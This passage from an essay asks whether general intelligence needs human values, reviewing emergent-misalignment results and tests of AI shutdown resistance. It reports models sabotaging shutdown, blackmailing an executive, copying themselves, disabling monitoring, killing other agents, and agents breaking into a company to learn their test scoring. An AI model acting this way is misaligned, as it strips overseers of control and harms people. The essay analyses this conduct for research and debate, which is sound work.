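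| Model | Average shift towards bad behaviour | Change in ability (percentage points) | Change in coherent answers (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
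| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Six of the eight models stayed within 1.7 points of their original ability, and five of those six improved slightly. The sixth, Llama-3.3-70B, lost 1.7 points, while its hostility to humans rose by about 35 per cent of the possible amount. That looks like a considerable change in values with very little change in competence.

Heylighen could point to the last column. An answer counts as coherent if it shows that the model understood the question and responded meaningfully, which is close to what he means by recognising relevance. Most of the models became much less coherent, but the loss wasn't proportional to the increase in bad behaviour. Qwen3-8B lost the most coherence while its behaviour shifted only moderately, so the researchers regard the loss as a side effect of the training.

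Gemma-4-31B is perhaps the clearest case against him. Its shift on deception alone was 0.425, and it lost almost no coherence and no measured ability. But deception was already common in all the models before the training, so the training did not turn an honest model dishonest. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed. The researchers suggest that its unusual design may have limited what the training could affect. If so, its good behaviour is weak evidence about whether its values and abilities can be separated.

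### How much has really changed?

Several researchers doubt that emergent misalignment amounts to a change of values. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* that the field needs stronger evidence, trained models on harmless data and still classed 4.5 to 5.9 per cent of coherent answers as misaligned. An earlier team had found about 4 per cent after training models on deliberately insecure code. Such low rates could come from eroded safety training or lost ability. Those causes don't so easily explain the 17 to 35 per cent that Vetter and colleagues found, because the models trained on good advice stayed near zero.

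The effect also depends on surface features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model then resisted further training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. This is a reason for caution about Wang and colleagues' finding that 200 harmless examples reversed the effect of training on insecure code. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) relays a broader worry that training on such narrow data is not a realistic model of how developers train models.

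Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that a model trained on harmful data switches to an evil persona. They measured how similar the original model's representation of each of 822 test questions was to its representation of the harmful training data. The less similar a question was, the less evil the answer after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting the same training content as code instead of advice, or the reverse, cut the rate of misalignment by about half on average.

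If Li and colleagues are right, the models have learned to answer some kinds of question badly, and this spreads to similar questions, but they haven't acquired a new final goal that governs everything they do. The experiments are then weaker evidence for orthogonality than they first appear, because an agent with a final goal should pursue it whatever the question's format. A model that writes that it would like to rule the world may also take no action towards doing so.

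But the experiments do count against Heylighen's prediction. He expects a model's human values to guide whatever it does, but a few thousand examples were enough to change what many models recommend. The experiments also support his claim about animals that values aren't in a separate module. An engineer who changes how a model writes code can unintentionally change what it says about humanity. This makes it harder to give a system exactly the goal you want, as with the light-seeking robot that Di Paolo and colleagues described, but Bostrom never denied that this is hard.

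The models ended up talking like human villains, about power and quick money, and none of them took up a goal like counting sand. The experiments show that training can move a model among values that people have written about, which is a much smaller range than the range of goals on Bostrom's graph.

### Do models resist being switched off?

Heylighen also predicts that language models won't try to preserve themselves. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews three sets of tests relevant to this prediction.

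In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would cause a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 when it was explicitly told to allow it. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied.

A simple rival explanation for these figures is that the model's instructions conflict. It is told to finish some problems and is then notified that it will be switched off before the end, with no clear indication of which matters more. It may interfere just because it guesses that the user wants the problems finished. The fall from 79 to 7 fits this explanation well.

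Palisade therefore rewrote the instructions in October 2025 to say clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else. Resistance fell in most models, but Grok 4 still interfered about 90 per cent of the time. *Existential Indifference* gives a top rate of 97 per cent for models told explicitly not to interfere. Ambiguity can't fully explain rates this high, but a model can disobey clear instructions without wishing to survive. The Palisade researchers suggest that training on maths and programming may reward models for getting round obstacles to the right answer, and a shutdown is one such obstacle.

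Anthropic put 16 models from several developers into a simulated business, where they had an ordinary task and access to the company's emails. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Several models tried to blackmail him, and telling them not to made this less common but did not eliminate it. The researchers had deliberately closed off less harmful options, and said they had not seen anything like this in real use. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that training on safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AI had cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and that the rate for its more recent models was at or close to zero.

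Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024. When o1 had a strongly worded goal and found out that its developers meant to replace it, it tried to copy itself in about 2 per cent of runs. In a related test, it tried to disable the system monitoring it in about 5 per cent of runs. Without the strong wording, it tried to disable the monitoring in less than 1 per cent of runs.

Chin concludes that self-preservation in these tests was a side effect of pursuing a goal, not a survival drive. If so, Heylighen is right that these models lack an organism's drive to stay alive, but wrong that this keeps them from treating survival as a means to a goal.

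### Agents on a grid

Masumori and Ikegami studied what language models do when nobody gives them a goal. Their agents lived on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. They used energy whether they moved or stood still, and died if they ran out. An agent could look for food, reproduce, share energy with other agents, or kill them and take their energy. The researchers described this world and the possible actions to the agents but didn't tell them to survive.

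In one test, two agents stood next to each other with no food anywhere and enough energy for at most 20 steps. In another, the researchers did set a task, which was to fetch treasure by a safe route or through deadly poison.

| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked when the instructions called it a game | Went for the treasure by the safe route | Went for the treasure through poison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
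| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human text has given these models habits that favour survival. The percentages are consistent with six runs per condition, so a difference of one or two runs means little, but some differences are larger.

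These results don't point to a single survival instinct. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour in half the runs to get more energy, yet it always went into the poison when told to. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison, but it never attacked, and it gave away some of its energy in 83 per cent of the runs without food. An animal that badly wanted to live would presumably try to protect itself in both situations.

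GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of runs under the ordinary description and 17 per cent when the instructions called the situation a game, although its energy was running out just as fast. People also behave differently when they learn that an emergency is only a drill, because they then have nothing to lose. GPT-4o, however, had the same amount to lose either way, which suggests that it was responding to what usually happens in stories about starvation and stories about games.

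This fits Heylighen's idea of borrowed concern better than it fits his prediction. People have written a great deal about staying alive, so a model that absorbs human values from text could also absorb the value they place on survival.

### Survival as a means or for its own sake

The evidence that the models value survival as a final goal is thin. Unless they do, these results don't support the view that every capable mind must value its own survival.

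The shutdown tests mostly gave the models unfinished work, so staying on was useful to them whether or not they cared about survival itself. Apollo's result suggests that survival was a means to the assigned goal, since the models tried to disable the monitoring less often when that goal was less strongly worded. One of Palisade's findings points the other way. Models resisted shutdown more when they learned that they would never run again, although the maths problems were the same. But a model that never runs again can't do any later work either, and it may also have learned from fiction how a machine facing permanent shutdown is supposed to behave.

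The agents on the grid had no assigned task in the attack test, so they couldn't have been trying to survive in order to complete one. However, the models may have taken survival to be the task, because a description of energy, death and killing reads like the rules of a survival game. The poison test doesn't do much to show that the models valued survival for its own sake. Even the models that always obeyed got less than half as far as GPT-4.1 did by the safe route. If the poison killed them on the way, a model that cared only about the treasure would also have had reason to avoid it.

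*Existential Indifference* describes a 2026 test in which a model decides whether new software should replace old software. Researchers tell the model either that it is the old system or that it is the proposed replacement. If it invents costs of switching when it is the old system, but dismisses the same costs when it is the replacement, it is favouring itself. This separates self-favouring from a general dislike of change, but it doesn't show whether the model wants to continue for its own sake or so that it can go on being useful.

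Other experiments make it less clear that self-concern is involved at all. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which studies how a small model chooses between continuing and stopping, mentions work by Potter and colleagues on models that act to preserve a *different* model. It also cautions that a model's choice to continue doesn't demonstrate any motive to preserve itself.

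A better test would give a model the same choice as the paperclip maker that has run out of wire. Researchers could tell the model, truthfully as far as it can check, that its work is complete or that its successor will finish the job equally well. They would then clearly tell it to allow the shutdown, but give it an easy way to prevent it. An agent that valued survival only as a means would have no reason to interfere. If a model kept interfering however the researchers described the situation, it would be behaving as though survival were one of its final goals.

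An enactivist may reply that no behaviour could establish this, because a model has no precarious existence to be concerned about. That is consistent, but it means language models can't be evidence that capable minds must care about themselves. The models that nearly always let Palisade switch them off are then a problem for that claim, because they are among the most broadly competent systems anyone has built. They might value survival slightly and give it up to obey, as an agent with a small survival bonus would, but they can't be putting it first.

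### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to have done so mainly to understand how the test would score them.

This is hard to reconcile with Heylighen's claim that a model selects only steps acceptable by ordinary human standards. Breaking into a company is not an acceptable way to find out how an examiner gives marks. The agents seem to have taken a harmful step because it served a further purpose, which he says language models won't do.

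He does allow for something similar elsewhere in the same paper, where he says a model trying to save its user's job might look for damaging information about the user's boss and use it for blackmail. He thinks developers can prevent such obvious wrongs with better safeguards. But if models need safeguards to stop them from choosing blackmail as a means, the values they absorb from text don't reliably filter their plans.

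On the other hand, METR's explanation doesn't involve any wish to survive or dominate, so it doesn't contradict his denial of those drives. An interest in scores is also a poor example of a human value learned from text, since reinforcement training gives a model good reason to care about its score whatever people have written. Such an interest is also somewhat closer to the goal of making paperclips than villainy is.

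### One kind of upbringing

If language models are generally intelligent, they are a counterexample to the claim that general intelligence requires a body to maintain or a life to lose, and any argument that relies on that claim is wrong. Jaeger disputes that they are generally intelligent, but he can use their failures as evidence only if he would have counted their successes as evidence against his view.

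These experiments are much less useful for choosing between borrowed concern and no concern. Every model tested learned from human writing, so none of them shows what a mind could do without it. The models are like 60 societies that all copied the same rule from one another. Testing more models would tell us more about this kind of training, but not whether a capable mind needs human values in its history.

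Testing this would require training a system that never encountered human language or judgements, perhaps by letting it act and experiment in a rich simulated world, with rewards for pursuing an arbitrary goal. If it handled unfamiliar situations as well as a language model does, it could not have borrowed that ability from humans. If every such system stayed narrow, however much experience it had, Heylighen's view would look much stronger.

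Even then, he would have shown only that a mind has to start with human values, not that it has to keep them. He warns that if AI agents could copy themselves with variations, selection might favour those that spread best, and the agents could evolve values that conflict with ours. He thinks their intelligence would make them much more dangerous than a computer virus. So he believes that an intelligent system could end up with final goals very different from those it learned from us, which is most of what a defender of orthogonality needs.
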